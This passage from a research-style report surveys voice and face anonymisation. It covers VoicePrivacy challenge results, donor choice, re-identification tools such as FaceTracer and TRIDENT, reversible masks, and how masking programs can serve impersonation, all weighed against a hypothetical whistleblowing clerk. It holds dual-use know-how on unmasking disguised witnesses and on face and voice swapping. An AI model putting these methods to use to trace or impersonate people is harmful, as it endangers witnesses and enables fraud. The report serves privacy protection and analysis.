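Shifting the formants gave no protection against an attacker with the same tool, and it garbled more words than any other method in the contest. The basic conversion method, B1, protected privacy only slightly better. B5 works the same way, but it uses a stronger speech recogniser to extract the content features and then rounds them off. Its much higher privacy score suggests that much of B1's weakness comes from traces of the speaker in the content features, although the two methods also choose donors differently.

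Six entries reached an EER of 40%, and four of those followed all the rules. T10-2, which had the best balance in the top group, did not. The rules required its team to mask the attacker's training data in the same way as the test data, with a newly chosen donor for each utterance, but the team departed from that procedure. This may have weakened the attacker and inflated the system's score. Stronger attackers have since lowered the scores of several leading systems, so the table is more useful for ranking approaches than for measuring how safe anyone would be.

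Averages also don't show differences between groups. The recogniser was far more accurate on unmasked men than on unmasked women (EERs of 0.4% and 8.8%). After masking, one entry protected women better than men (EERs of 34% and 20%), while another protected men better (37%, against 24% for women).

The test conditions are also easier than the clerk's would be. The privacy and word scores come from LibriSpeech, a collection of clean recordings of volunteers reading audiobooks, and the emotion scores come from ten actors. The clerk would be speaking spontaneously, perhaps in a car, and in earlier work, masking noisy, spontaneous speech could distort the words.

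### The price of keeping emotion

Having a text-to-speech program read out a transcript hid speakers almost perfectly, but the emotion classifier then scored close to the 25% it would get by guessing and recognised almost none of the sad clips. Another team tried to restore the emotion by giving the program the original pitch and typical patterns for each emotion. The emotion score was no better, at 29.4%, and the EER dropped slightly, to 46.3%.

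The Johns Hopkins team's entries show the trade-off between privacy and preserving emotion. T8-1 reads out a transcript, T8-2 matches slices of sound, and three others choose between the two methods at random for each utterance. T8-5, the most private of these mixtures, had an EER of 41.3%, compared with 6.9% for T8-2, but its emotion recall was about 10 percentage points lower. T8-1's EER was only 8 points higher than T8-5's, and its emotion recall was another 17 points lower.

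A mixture of the two methods is better suited to a contest than to protecting a witness, even though it looks like a good trade-off on those figures, because each of the clerk's sentences goes through only one method. If an attacker could tell which sentences had gone through the weaker method, he could concentrate on those.

Systems designed to preserve emotion did better. T9 computes emotion features from the original speech and feeds them to the synthesiser. It kept 61.0% emotion recall at an EER of 34.5%. Among entries that obeyed the rules and passed 40% EER, T8-5 had the best emotion recall, at 47.1%. T9 kept about 14 more points of emotion recall than T8-5, but its EER was about 7 points lower. The size of this trade-off depends on how well a system separates a speaker's feelings from the habits of her voice.

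### Choosing the new voice

The donor affects how much a converted voice reveals, even if the rest of the system stays the same. B1 builds its donor from a pool of real voices. It finds the 200 embeddings furthest from the clerk's, picks 100 at random and averages them, so the donor is not any single volunteer's voice. Because B1 chooses the 200 by their distance from her voice, the average may carry a faint trace of it.

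T10 blends an average voice, s̄, with a randomly generated one, ŝ:

donor = α × s̄ + (1 − α) × ŝ

With α at 0.9 the EER was 36.9% and emotion recall 64.5%. Lowering α to 0.8 made the donor more random and gave 40.4% and 60.8%. (The team's departure from the rules affects both EERs.)

B3 uses a neural network to generate an embedding and accepts it only if its cosine similarity to the original speaker's embedding is below 0.7. As with generated faces, the resulting voice could still resemble a real person's by chance.

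If everyone is converted to the same voice, the choice of voice can't be linked to the original speaker. *LiveAnon* (2026), a masking system for live speech, converts everyone to the voice of one speaker, using a three-second sample from a public collection of recordings. In a conversation, though, listeners would struggle to tell the participants apart, and one real volunteer's voice would be used for whatever anyone said.

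The 2024 contest allowed either a single voice for all or a new one for each utterance. A new voice each time makes it harder to connect two recordings of the same person, so an attacker who identifies one doesn't necessarily expose the others. But in a television interview, the clerk's voice would change with every sentence, which would be very hard to listen to. A broadcaster would use one donor voice throughout, and anyone who heard that voice again would know it was the same witness. An attacker could also combine ten minutes of her speech, whereas the contest scored each short utterance separately.

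Doctors reviewing a masked consultation may need to know whether the patient is a man or a woman, and choosing a donor of the same gender preserves this. In the 2024 test, one masking tool hid speakers better with same-gender donors, which gave an EER close to 50%, than with random donors, which gave a much lower one. This was unexpected, because an attacker who knows that the donor and speaker have the same gender can rule out about half the candidates.

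Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers with Adversarial Learning*, traced this to the test itself. When they replaced the recogniser with a larger one, the EERs for two versions of the tool fell to 22.4% and 17.0%. A further experiment showed that the recogniser had mostly learned the donor voices. Its embeddings identified the donor correctly more than 90% of the time but the original speaker only about 12% of the time.

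They then trained the recogniser to ignore the donor. For B5 with same-gender donors, this lowered the EER from 17.4% to 13.9%. With random donors it made no clear difference. A high EER can therefore result from the donor's voice confusing the recogniser rather than from the original voice being removed.

### What conversion leaves in place

Speaking rhythm is one of the strongest clues to a speaker's identity that conversion leaves behind. The telecoms company Orange entered six versions of a system in the 2024 contest. One version predicted new timing and pitch from the content of the speech, and another copied them from the original speaker. Copying raised emotion recall from 32.2% to 37.0% but cut the EER from 28.5% to 15.2%. Franzreb and colleagues found a similar effect with the method that matches slices of sound, whose EER rose from 6.3% to 19.1% when they altered the length of each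 speech sound and limited the variety of ways to pronounce it.

Accent can survive conversion because content features capture how a person pronounces a word as well as which word it is. *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (2026) is about this problem. A transcript discards accent but still keeps the speaker's vocabulary and favourite phrases.

Names and other identifying details need separate treatment. Even a perfect new voice won't hide the clerk if she mentions that she shares an office with the minister's driver. Most software for this finds names and removes them. Tomashenko and colleagues consider that insufficient, because an attacker may still infer the meaning from the surrounding words. *Toward Complete Speaker Anonymization* (2026) combines voice masking with the removal of personal details in a system meant for live speech.

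Background sound, such as a station announcement behind a caller's voice, can reveal where someone was. A tool's high score on studio-quality audiobooks does not indicate whether it will remove such sounds.

### A stronger attacker in 2026

The fourth challenge opened in March 2026, with entries due by the end of June and results to be presented at a workshop alongside the Interspeech conference in Sydney. In *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues say the attacker's recogniser trains first on about 9,000 hours of converted speech from many tools, then on speech from the tool under attack. The contest now covers French, Spanish and German as well as English.

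The organisers ran the new attacker against old reference systems. The EER fell from 34.3% to 21.3% for B5, and from 30.3% to 14.3% for B4, which uses a neural audio codec. Part of the drop may come from a change in the test, which now includes male-female pairs, whose voices are usually easy to tell apart. *LiveAnon* warns against comparing the two years' EERs directly.

BM2 and BM3, new reference systems for several languages, give more evidence about rhythm. Both transcribe speech and read it out in a generated voice, but BM2 also keeps a modified version of the original timing, pitch and loudness. BM2's EER averaged 11.8% over the four languages, compared with 40.5% for BM3.

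BM3 did much worse in English (22.7%) than in the other three languages (about 46% to 47%), although it should pass on almost nothing but the words. This may be because the recogniser used what people were saying to identify them. The test speech comes from audiobooks, and a reader who appears twice may be reading the same book both times.

In *Restorable Multilingual Voice Anonymization via Audio Watermarking*, Zheng, Hua and Miao (2026) rebuilt T24, which they describe as one of the top-performing submissions. T24 transcribes the speech with Whisper and computes an embedding of the speaker's emotion. It then searches a bank of voices for the 50 clips with the most similar emotion, picks one at random and has a text-to-speech program read the transcript in that clip's voice and mood.

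Their copy had an average EER of 39.9% against an attacker who had trained on T24's output, and 44.9% against one who hadn't. For English, the EER against the trained attacker was about 31%. Emotion recall was 56.5%, compared with 78.9% for unmasked speech. The 2024 transcript system kept far less of the emotion, though it was tested with a different classifier and different clips. Masking with T24 raised the word error rate from 4.9% to 8.5%.

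### Call centres, consultations and research interviews

Researchers mention many uses for voice masking, but mostly as reasons for their work rather than as cases they have studied. Tomashenko and colleagues give the example of a call centre that sends recordings to an outside company for analysis. The company may need to know whether callers are angry but doesn't need to know who they are. In the researchers' view, keeping the emotion is generally compatible with European data protection law if nobody can link it to the caller and it doesn't reveal sensitive health information.

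Franzreb and colleagues say that voice conversion for medical consultations needs to preserve the speaker's gender. Some of the same researchers earlier tested how people perceive masked video and sound for remote psychotherapy. Live calls also need fast conversion, because waiting for a whole sentence before converting it would make conversation awkward.

Zheng and colleagues consider an institution that shares masked research interviews but may later need to establish who was speaking, for example to settle a dispute. They hide the speaker's identity in the masked recording as a watermark, a signal too faint to hear. To make the watermark, they compute an embedding of 192 numbers from the original voice and keep only the sign of each number, which gives 192 bits. They then split the recording into 12 parts and hide 16 bits in each.

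The decoder recovered the bits intact from about 99% of undamaged recordings, and matching them to known speakers gave an equal error rate of just under 1%. Stretching or compressing the recording in time badly disrupted the watermark. The scheme also relies on the institution keeping the decoding software private. Zheng and colleagues built theirs from a publicly available watermarking model, and acknowledge that anyone with the decoder and suitable recordings of the speakers could identify them as the institution can.

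## Identifying the person behind a swapped face or converted voice

The watermark that Zheng and colleagues hide in masked interviews lets an institution establish later who was speaking. Most masked recordings have no watermark, but they may still retain enough of the original face or voice for software to identify the person. Ordinary recognisers usually miss these traces because their developers trained them on unaltered faces and voices. Researchers have since trained recognisers on swapped faces and converted speech, mostly to catch fraudsters, and these can often identify the original person when an ordinary recogniser does little better than chance.

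### Why a trace remains

A face swap replaces a person's identity but keeps everything else, such as their expression. If any of their identity remains in what is kept, it ends up in the result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *FACETRACER*. They generated 50 pictures each of six invented people, all with nearly the same expression, and measured the expressions with a network called EMOCA. The measurements for different people were very similar, with cosine similarities above 0.9, yet a simple classifier identified the person from them with over 99% accuracy. This suggests that the measurements recorded identity as well as expression. The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because the 50 pictures of each person were almost identical. The classifier may have relied on slight differences in expression.

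Face swapping also transfers the donor's identity imperfectly. When Zhang and colleagues compared video frames of one person in different poses, the embeddings had a similarity of only about 0.8. A swapped face is therefore mostly the donor, with a little of the original person.

Even a small trace of the original face can be enough to identify the person. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for resemblance to the donor and one for resemblance to the ministry clerk, and the swapped picture gives (0.96, 0.28). These numbers are also its cosine similarities to the donor and the clerk, so an ordinary recogniser names the donor. If software subtracts the donor's part, (0.96, 0), what remains is (0, 0.28). Cosine similarity depends on direction and not length, so the remainder's similarity to the clerk is 1. In a real picture, lighting, pose and faults in the swap also leave traces,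 and a network has to learn which traces come from the original person.

### FaceTracer

Zhang and colleagues' program, FaceTracer, learns this from examples. They trained a version for each of four face-swapping methods, each on 113,000 to 274,000 swapped pictures and about 28,000 unaltered ones. They labelled every swapped picture with the original person, so a network that followed the donor's features would get the answer wrong. One part of the program computes features of the suspect picture. Another compares them with a photo of the donor and suppresses what the two share. If investigators have no photo of the donor, the program uses a blank picture instead.

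The training formula, which face and voice recognisers also use, gives each person in the training set a direction. If φ is the angle between a picture's embedding and the right person's direction, and φⱼ the angle to another person j, the loss is:

L = −log [ e^(s·cos(φ + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(φ + m)) + sum over all j of e^(s·cos φⱼ) ) ]

Zhang and colleagues set the scale s to 64 and the margin m to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. The margin deliberately makes the task harder. The formula scores an embedding 40 degrees from the right direction as if it were 69 degrees away, so training keeps pulling pictures of the same person together even when the network can already tell people apart.

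The test used 2,000 held-out "identities" from the 30,000 in CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. For each swapped picture, FaceTracer had to pick the original person from those 2,000. The table gives the share of pictures for which its first guess was right.

| Swapping method | Donor photos in training and test | Donor photos in training only | No donor photos | Ordinary recogniser |
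|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiRes | 98.8% | 99.3% | 93.3% | 0.04% |
| FaceShifter | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0.03% |
| SimSwap | 99.1% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 0.03% |
| InfoSwap | 98.0% | 98.2% | 91.8% | 0.09% |

Random guessing would be right 0.05% of the time, so the ordinary recogniser was useless. This is surprisingly poor, since the ordinary recogniser in Muştu and Ekenel's test identified 14.1% of people after SimSwap. One likely reason is that the donors came from the same 2,000 people, so the recogniser would usually name the donor. This can't be the whole explanation, because the original person was among its ten best guesses only 0.4% to 0.7% of the time, and chance would give 0.5%.

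FaceTracer also worked on swapping methods it wasn't trained on. The version trained on HiRes identified the person behind 97.1% of InfoSwap pictures when it had donor photos, and 87.8% when it had none in training or testing. On 1,000 pictures from six methods, it identified 92.8%. Accuracy fell on MegaFS and DiffSwap, the two methods that don't explicitly separate identity from attributes. On 50 pictures made with two commercial apps, Faceover and DeepFaker, FaceTracer was right 100% and 96% of the time. Swapping a face twice, with two different donors, did little to hide the person, and accuracy stayed between 84.7% and 100%. Noise designed to mislead FaceTracer worked only when strong enough to spoil the picture.

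These figures depend heavily on which photos were in the pool. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the pool photos differed from the ones they swapped. But CelebA-HQ contains only 30,000 photographs in total, and their training set had 27,816 unaltered photos for 28,000 identities. That is about one photo each, so the pool probably held the very photographs they had swapped. (They do note that the number of images varies between identities.)

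If so, FaceTracer may have been matching photographs as much as people. Zhang and colleagues mapped the areas that influenced its answers and found that it relied on the hair, face shape, cheeks, forehead and bridge of the nose. A swap changes these areas least, so they would match the source photograph almost exactly, including the position of the hair and the light on the forehead. A ministry would instead have the clerk's staff photo, perhaps with a different haircut. The results show that a swapped picture retains enough information to find the picture it came from, but not that it retains enough to find the same woman in a photo taken three years earlier.

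FaceTracer did worse on video. It performed poorly with a single frame from FaceForensics++, the collection Muştu and Ekenel also used, and Zhang and colleagues attributed this to low resolution. Accuracy rose considerably when they averaged the results from several frames, and a ten-minute interview would give an attacker many frames to use.

### Other ways to undo or get round a mask

Claims about face masking had often been overstated before FaceTracer. In *Fantômas*, Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022) tried to reverse 15 ways of anonymising a face and found that 11 were at least partly reversible. An attacker can undo the alteration, rebuild the missing detail, or do both. If a recogniser can identify the rebuilt face, the masking has failed, even if the masked face looked nothing like the person.

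A mask can also fail without revealing anything about the face underneath. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) describes attacks on masking systems in which the attacker searches for 192 people in a gallery of 107,676 entries. Some searches start from one masked picture and look for another of the same person. With a system called PerceptFace, an ordinary search put the right person first 91.7% of the time, before any special attack, because the system gives a person much the same new face each time. *FaceLinkGen* compares this with a phone that replaces its hardware address with a false but unchanging one. Shops can still follow the phone from place to place without knowing the real address.

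Using the same invented face in two broadcasts would link them to each other, as would using the same donor voice. The clerk could avoid this with a new face each time, but that rules out schemes such as van Hoorn's, in which a patient keeps one face across visits.

### Tracing converted voices

Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Who is Speaking Actually?*, used a program called AutoVC to convert recordings of 100 people into 10,000 clips. An ordinary recogniser matched 1.84% of the clips to the original speaker, close to the 1% expected from guessing. The researchers concluded that conversion does not leak the original speaker's identity, but their test shows only that one recogniser, which had not been trained for the task, found no leak in the output of one program.

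The 2024 Source Speaker Tracing Challenge used recognisers trained on converted speech. Entrants received pairs of converted clips and had to decide whether the same person had originally spoken both. Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) made the clips by running recordings of audiobook readers through 16 conversion programs, as they describe in *The Database and Benchmark for the Source Speaker Tracing Challenge 2024*. Half of the pairs with the same original speaker had different donors, and half of the pairs with different original speakers had the same donor, so a recogniser that followed the donor's voice would do no better than chance.

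The winning entry had an average EER of 16.8% over the 16 programs, compared with 20.6% for the organisers' own system. It came from Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Speaker Contrastive Learning for Source Speaker Tracing*. They trained a recogniser on ordinary speech, then on a mixture of ordinary and converted speech, and finally on converted speech alone. In the last stage, the recogniser also had to pick out the original speaker's ordinary voice from among five other people's. If e is the embedding of a converted clip, v the embedding of the right person's ordinary voice, and the sum covers all six candidates, the added loss is:

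L = −log [ exp(cos(e, v)/τ) / sum of exp(cos(e, candidate)/τ) ]

The number τ controls how sharply the formula separates close scores. Suppose τ is 0.1, and the clip has a similarity of 0.5 to the right voice and 0.2 to each of the five others. The fraction is then 148/(148 + 5 × 7.4), or 0.80, and the loss is 0.22. If all six similarities were 0.2, the fraction would be one sixth and the loss 1.79. Adding this loss lowered the EER from 18.6% to 16.8%.

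How well a recogniser can identify the original speaker depends heavily on the conversion program. When Li and colleagues trained and tested a recogniser on the same program, the EER was between 5.6% and 11.5% for six programs but about 30% for two others. Those two were SigVC, which has a component that removes speaker information, and kNN-VC, the slice-matching method, which builds its output entirely from the donor's speech.

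Those results for kNN-VC seem inconsistent with the 2024 VoicePrivacy contest, where an entry that matched slices in the same way had an EER of only 6.9%. The gap may be because the VoicePrivacy attacker averaged several recordings of each known person, whereas the tracing contest compared single clips and included many pairs with different speakers but the same donor. A method that resists one kind of attacker may therefore do badly against another.

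Recognisers were also less accurate on programs they had not been trained on. One trained only on the program AGAIN-VC had an EER of 9.0% on that program and between 36% and 51% on the other 15. Training on eight programs lowered the EER for many of the rest, but it was still 45.4% for DiffVC, which was not among the eight. A broadcaster can therefore gain some protection by keeping its choice of program secret, though this protection shrinks as attackers train on more programs.

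### Stronger attackers for the VoicePrivacy systems

The VoicePrivacy organisers define a system's privacy as the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves against it. An EER measured with one attacker is therefore only an upper limit on the system's privacy. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) then invited other teams to attack seven masking systems, including B5 and the entries T8-5 and T10-2. The attackers had the masked recordings, a description of each system and, where available, its software.

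Eleven teams made 55 submissions. The best attackers cut the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, a relative reduction of 25% to 44%. On six of the seven systems, the best attacker used a recogniser trained on ordinary speech and then adjusted it using masked speech, whereas the organisers' attacker was trained on masked speech alone.

Tomashenko and colleagues concluded that earlier tests had overestimated the protection from voice masking, because high equal error rates (EERs) sometimes reflected an attacker that generalised poorly. The best masking systems still gave moderate protection, with EERs above 25%. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* also reports that the ranking changed, so the system that looked safest against the organisers' attacker was not necessarily safest against a better one.

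*Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (October 2026) proposes a defence against attackers who mask recordings of known people and compare them with a masked clip. It uses carefully designed noise to disrupt the attacker's masking, so that the resulting copies no longer resemble the published clip. The EER often reached 50%, and protection remained stronger even when attackers knew about the noise and tried to remove it. However, the defence presumably depends on the attacker's recordings containing the noise, and an old recording of a ministry staff meeting would not.

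### TRIDENT

The strongest results on tracing voices come from TRIDENT, a program that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expose Your Disguise*, built at Zhejiang University and the payments company Ant Group. It has a main network that looks for the original speaker and two helpers. One helper learns which conversion program produced a clip, because different programs hide a voice in different ways. The other learns to recognise the donor. During training, an extra loss pushes the main network away from the donor's voice:

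L = L_speaker + λ × (average similarity on converted clips − average similarity on genuine clips)

The similarity is the cosine between the main network's embedding and the donor helper's. The two embeddings should differ for a converted clip, because two people contributed to it, and agree for a genuine clip, which has only one speaker. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and found that raising it to 0.15 made the main network worse at its own task.

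TRIDENT was tested on seven conversion programs, using three reference clips for each of 40 audiobook readers who had not appeared in its training. Its first guess was right 91.0% of the time, ranging from 77.4% to 97.8% depending on the conversion program. An ordinary recogniser, ECAPA-TDNN, was right between 1.7% and 11.2% of the time on the same clips, where guessing would give 2.5%. This undercuts the conclusion Ren and colleagues drew in 2023, since an ordinary recogniser can score near chance on clips that another system traces easily.

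The test used a pool of only 40 people, which makes identification easier. When Zhang and colleagues repeated it with larger pools on four of the programs, average accuracy across those four fell.

| People in the pool | First guess right | EER |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95.5% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 81.5% | 5.2% |
| 231 | 70.1% | 4.6% |

The EER hardly changes between 100 and 231 people because it measures errors on pairs of voices. A search gets harder as the pool grows because more strangers have a chance to score highest. The 40-person test was also easier because all its clips and reference recordings came from audiobooks, and a reader probably often used the same microphone for both.

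Zhang and colleagues tested phone calls by playing the clips through a loudspeaker into an iPhone 13, which sent them over a mobile network to an iPhone 11. They also sent clips through Discord, an internet calling service, at two quality settings. They report that the first guess for converted speech was right 86.0% of the time on average across the three channels. It was right about 79% of the time on the phone, compared with 89% and 90% on Discord. Accuracy on the phone fell to between 61% and 64% for VQVC and BNE, two programs whose output was already rough.

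Zhang and colleagues tested TRIDENT, which was trained only on English, on Spanish, French, German, Chinese, Amharic and Finnish, as well as on a new collection of English recordings. On average, the original speaker was among its five best guesses 97.7% of the time, though accuracy dropped noticeably on Chinese. This test is easy because each collection had only 18 to 30 speakers, and five random guesses among 20 people would include the right one a quarter of the time. On four conversion programs missing from its training, TRIDENT's first guess was right about 72% of the time.

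Its accuracy also depends on how much speech the attacker has. Its first guess was right 79.8% of the time with one reference clip per person and 95.9% with 20. One second of converted speech was too short to be very useful, but five seconds gave usable results. The clerk's interview lasts ten minutes, and her employer may have hours of recorded meetings.

Converting a clip twice gave limited protection. Accuracy was 82.3% when two programs converted it in turn and 89.0% when one program converted it to two donors' voices in succession. Zhang and colleagues excluded speech generated from a transcript from the study because it contains no trace of the original voice.

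### Masks that open with a key

Some masking tools let a chosen person reverse the mask. The user gives the tool a picture x and a secret key k, and the tool produces a masked face. Anyone with the same key can turn it back:

masked = hide(x, k)

x ≈ restore(masked, k)

*Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) proposes a new method of this kind and compares it with three earlier ones, RiDDLE, G²Face and iFADIT. It tested them with three recognisers, each set to wrongly match one pair of strangers in a thousand. The recognisers matched between 91.0% and 99.6% of pairs of unaltered images of the same person. They matched between 0.1% and 1.7% of faces masked by the three earlier methods to their originals. An open search can be a harder test of masking, since Muştu and Ekenel's search found the right person for 7.5% of the clips masked with G²Face.

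Restoring the face is harder than hiding it. The diffusion method ranked first or second among the methods compared at recovering a face that recognisers could match to the original. iFADIT failed to recover a recognisable face, and RiDDLE could do so only with additional data, which must be stored and could leak.

Ren and colleagues proposed a counterpart for voices, VoxTracer. Users of a conversion service register their voices, and the service hides each user's voice embedding in the converted speech. The speech generator normally starts from random numbers, which VoxTracer replaces with an encoded version of the embedding. The service can later recover the embedding by running the generator backwards. VoxTracer identified speakers with nearly 100% accuracy after heavy compression, in some tests from clips as short as 0.74 seconds, and could rebuild something close to the original voice.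 This accuracy comes entirely from the hidden embedding, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary conversion reveals about the original speaker.

With VoxTracer, the conversion service can unmask the speaker. Face-swapping systems leave open who holds the key, and that choice matters more than the quality of the restored picture. A hospital could reasonably keep the keys to its own patients' videos, because its doctors already know who the patients are. If a broadcaster held the clerk's key, a court could order it to hand the key over, or an intruder could steal it. If the clerk held it herself, her superiors could pressure her. Splitting the key between her and the broadcaster would make theft harder, but neither could then restore the video alone.

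A broadcaster could instead store the original footage and publish an ordinary mask. It would face the same risk of theft or a court order, but it could destroy the footage once it no longer needed it. With a reversible mask, every copy of the published video contains a locked version of the clerk's face. The broadcaster can delete its key but can't recall the copies, and anyone who had already obtained the key could still unlock them. A reversible mask therefore adds risk and no benefit for a witness who never needs to prove who she was.

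### Tracing a fraudster and tracing a witness

FaceTracer gives the example of a criminal who wears the face of a victim's boss in a video call, and TRIDENT is aimed at similar cases. Technically, the clerk has done the same thing as the criminal by putting another face or voice over her own, so a program that identifies the criminal from a recording will also identify her.

The ministry could afford such tools. FaceTracer took 24 to 28 hours to train on a single graphics card, and TRIDENT took 80 hours on four. Both teams have published their code.

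Zhang and colleagues expect FaceTracer's users to be trusted bodies, such as police forces, that can maintain large identity pools. Few others have photos of a whole population, but this gives witnesses little protection, because someone hunting a witness rarely needs a large pool. The ministry already knows that the speaker saw the contractor's envelopes, so its pool can be the staff, or even just the people who worked on that floor.

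A small pool also makes the search more reliable. At TRIDENT's EER of 4.6%, about 46,000 innocent people would match in a police database of a million voices, while about one would match among 20 people who could have seen the envelopes. The police have the harder task because they often have no idea who made a fraudulent call. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by having investigators use phone numbers or bank transfers to narrow the field to a few suspects before using TRIDENT.

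Organizations other than the police also hold large pools. The TRIDENT paper cites mass collection by social media companies, banks and prisons as evidence that voice databases are realistic, and its program needs no more than three clips of each person. In some cases the police are the danger. A database that helps them find a fraudster in one country could help security forces in another find the refugees in *Welcome to Chechnya*.

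The witness does have one advantage over the fraudster, because she doesn't need to deceive anyone in real time. A fraudster on a live call has to sound natural and answer at once, which is why TRIDENT's developers consider text-to-speech too slow. The witness could have software read out a transcript instead of using her own voice, since viewers who had seen a caption about the disguise would accept an artificial one. Only her wording could then give her away. Adding noise to her voice is a poorer option. At a noise level where listeners rated the speech 1.8 out of 5 for naturalness, TRIDENT still ranked the original speaker among its five best guesses 91.5% of the time.

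If a search finds no match, TRIDENT's developers suggest storing the recovered voiceprint and trying again as the database grows. This makes sense for a fraud investigation, but a witness whose interview stays online needs a disguise that withstands later recognisers and databases as well as those available on the day of the broadcast.

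## What turns a masking tool into an impersonation tool

The same program can produce the ministry clerk's disguise and a fraudster's, but some masking programs can't copy a chosen person. The ability to do so depends mainly on what a program accepts as a donor.

### What the program accepts as a donor

| Donor input | Examples | Change needed to copy a chosen person |
|---|---|---|
| Any photo or voice sample | SimSwap, InSwapper, XTTSv2, FAMS with a second photo | None |
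| Invented identities only | CFA-Net, van Hoorn's key-based faces, the voice system B3 | Bypass the step that invents the identity |
| No donor | DeepPrivacy2, the formant-shifting system B2 | Build or train a different generator |

In a program that accepts any donor, very little separates an invented face from a real one. Vu, Do and colleagues (2022), in *Face Swapping as A Simple Arithmetic Operation*, treat a face as the sum of an identity code and a style code, which are both lists of numbers. To swap a face, they add the donor's identity code to the original person's style code. They can also mix several donors:

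new face = α₁ × identity₁ + α₂ × identity₂ + α₃ × identity₃ + style

The weights α add up to 1. If each is one third, the result is a blend of three donors and matches none of them exactly. If the weights are 1, 0 and 0, the result is the first donor. Vu and colleagues list privacy protection among the uses of face swapping, but they train their network to maximise similarity to the donor.

Most programs that accept only invented identities are face swappers with an extra step in front. CFA-Net calculates a new embedding, then passes it to a generator trained by swapping real people's faces. An invented embedding has the same form as the deputy minister's, so the generator could probably draw a face from either. The limit was even looser for Muştu and Ekenel, who took their donors from 5,000 generated faces but used swapping programs that would have accepted any photo.

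DeepPrivacy2 is different because its generator has no donor input, so there is nowhere to put the deputy minister's face.

A masking tool that needs no donor can still be close to an impersonation tool. *Reverse Personalization* (Kung, Varanka and Sebe, 2025) starts from software that generates pictures of a particular person. Its formula is close to NullFace's and puts a weight λ on the person's identity, with a positive λ strengthening the likeness. To hide someone, the method takes that person's embedding and makes λ negative, so the picture looks less like them. A user could copy another person instead just by supplying that person's photo and making λ positive.

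### Missing one person and hitting another

FAMS shows how differently one model can perform at hiding people and impersonating them. Kung and colleagues trained it to swap faces, using 153,414 pairs of pictures in which InSwapper made the altered versions. They withheld the donor's photo in a random 10% of the training examples, so the model also learned to work without one. They suggest that a documentary maker might want to give an interviewee a specific virtual identity, which is a legitimate reason to keep the donor input.

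Kung and colleagues tested FAMS as a swapper by measuring how often a face recogniser picked out the donor.

| Program | Donor found, celebrity portraits | Donor found, Flickr photos | Picture quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InSwapper | 87.1% | 83.0% | 0.36–0.37 |
| BlendFace | 69.3% | 64.2% | 0.51–0.53 |
| FAMS | 56.6% | 31.0% | 0.72–0.73 |
| DiffSwap | 11.4% | 16.2% | 0.54–0.55 |

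FAMS hid more than 96% of people at its strongest masking setting, but as a swapper it matched the intended donor in only about a third of the Flickr photos. The two aims are:

masking: similarity(result, original person) < threshold

impersonation: similarity(result, chosen donor) > threshold

Almost any stranger's face meets the masking condition. Suppose a recogniser wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a thousand, and a program gives the clerk a stranger's face at random. The recogniser will fail to match the new face to the clerk 999 times in 1,000, but it will match it to the deputy minister only once in 1,000. Far more faces therefore work for masking than for impersonation.

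Matching a specific donor also requires a training signal that masking doesn't need. In *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026) swapped the faces in 64 videos, using donors who resembled the original person to varying degrees. Identity similarity to the original video varied by more than 0.75, but the average reconstruction error in the face region varied by less than 0.05. Slightly blurring the video caused about as much error as changing the person. A model that learns only by reconstructing pictures therefore gets little correction when it draws the wrong person.

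Shchekotov, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) removed the identity loss from the final stage of training *ALADDIN*, a face swapper from Constructor University and the identity-verification company Sumsub. Average similarity to the donor fell from 0.41 to 0.21, but the swapped faces followed the original person's head position and expression more closely. FAMS has no identity loss, which may be why it matches donors poorly. That can't be the whole reason, because DiffSwap has one and did worse.

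A program that copies the donor well may still hide the original person badly. If the donor's and the clerk's embeddings are at right angles, a picture with a similarity of 0.6 to the donor can have a similarity of up to 0.8 to the clerk, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Two tests of the same four face swappers suggest this matters in practice. Shchekotov and colleagues searched for the donor among 1,000 photos, and Muştu and Ekenel searched for the original person among 889 people in videos.

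| Program | Donor found | Original person found |
|---|---|---|
| REFace | 88.8% | 2.3% |
| SimSwap | 81.9% | 14.1% |
| FaceDancer | 78.8% | 43.5% |
| E4S | 77.9% | 6.8% |

FaceDancer and E4S are almost equally good at copying a donor, but FaceDancer leaves six times as many people identifiable. The comparison is rough, because the two research groups used different pictures and recognisers, and Shchekotov and colleagues covered everything outside the face before they searched. Still, a newsroom can't choose a masking tool by its score for copying donors.

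### Live calls

On a live call, an impersonator can answer questions, and a masked caller can talk to a doctor or a journalist without recording anything first. The software has to process video as fast as the camera captures it, at about 25 frames a second, and add little delay.

Frick and colleagues tested this on a computer with a GeForce 2080 Ti, an older consumer graphics card. Of four facial reenactment programs, the fastest took 0.051 seconds per frame, or about 20 frames per second, and the others took between 0.11 and 0.23 seconds. Live face swapping was already possible, but it failed when a hand passed in front of the face. Frick's team trained a network to find the parts of the face that remained visible. Its faster version ran at 24 frames per second, though quick movements and motion blur still caused errors.

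Luo and colleagues' newer program, StreamingSwap, processes 21 frames a second on one RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, but its 1.8-second delay would make conversation awkward. The older InSwapper ran at 28.6 frames a second on the same card with a 0.05-second delay. It also matched the donor more closely (0.74 against 0.58), but StreamingSwap was better at keeping the original head position, lighting and gaze.

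Face-swapping errors during a live call are worse for a witness than for a fraudster. A fraudster can blame a distorted face on a bad connection. If the software misses a witness's face for even one frame, the person at the other end has seen her and may have recorded it. An editor can check a recorded interview frame by frame before anyone else sees it, as the makers of *Welcome to Chechnya* did, but nobody can do that during a call.

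### Swapping face and voice together

*UniSwap* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Alibaba, uses one model to replace a speaker's appearance and voice. A user supplies the original video, one picture of the donor and a clip of the donor's voice. The model generates sound and picture together, so it can fit the lips to the new speech.

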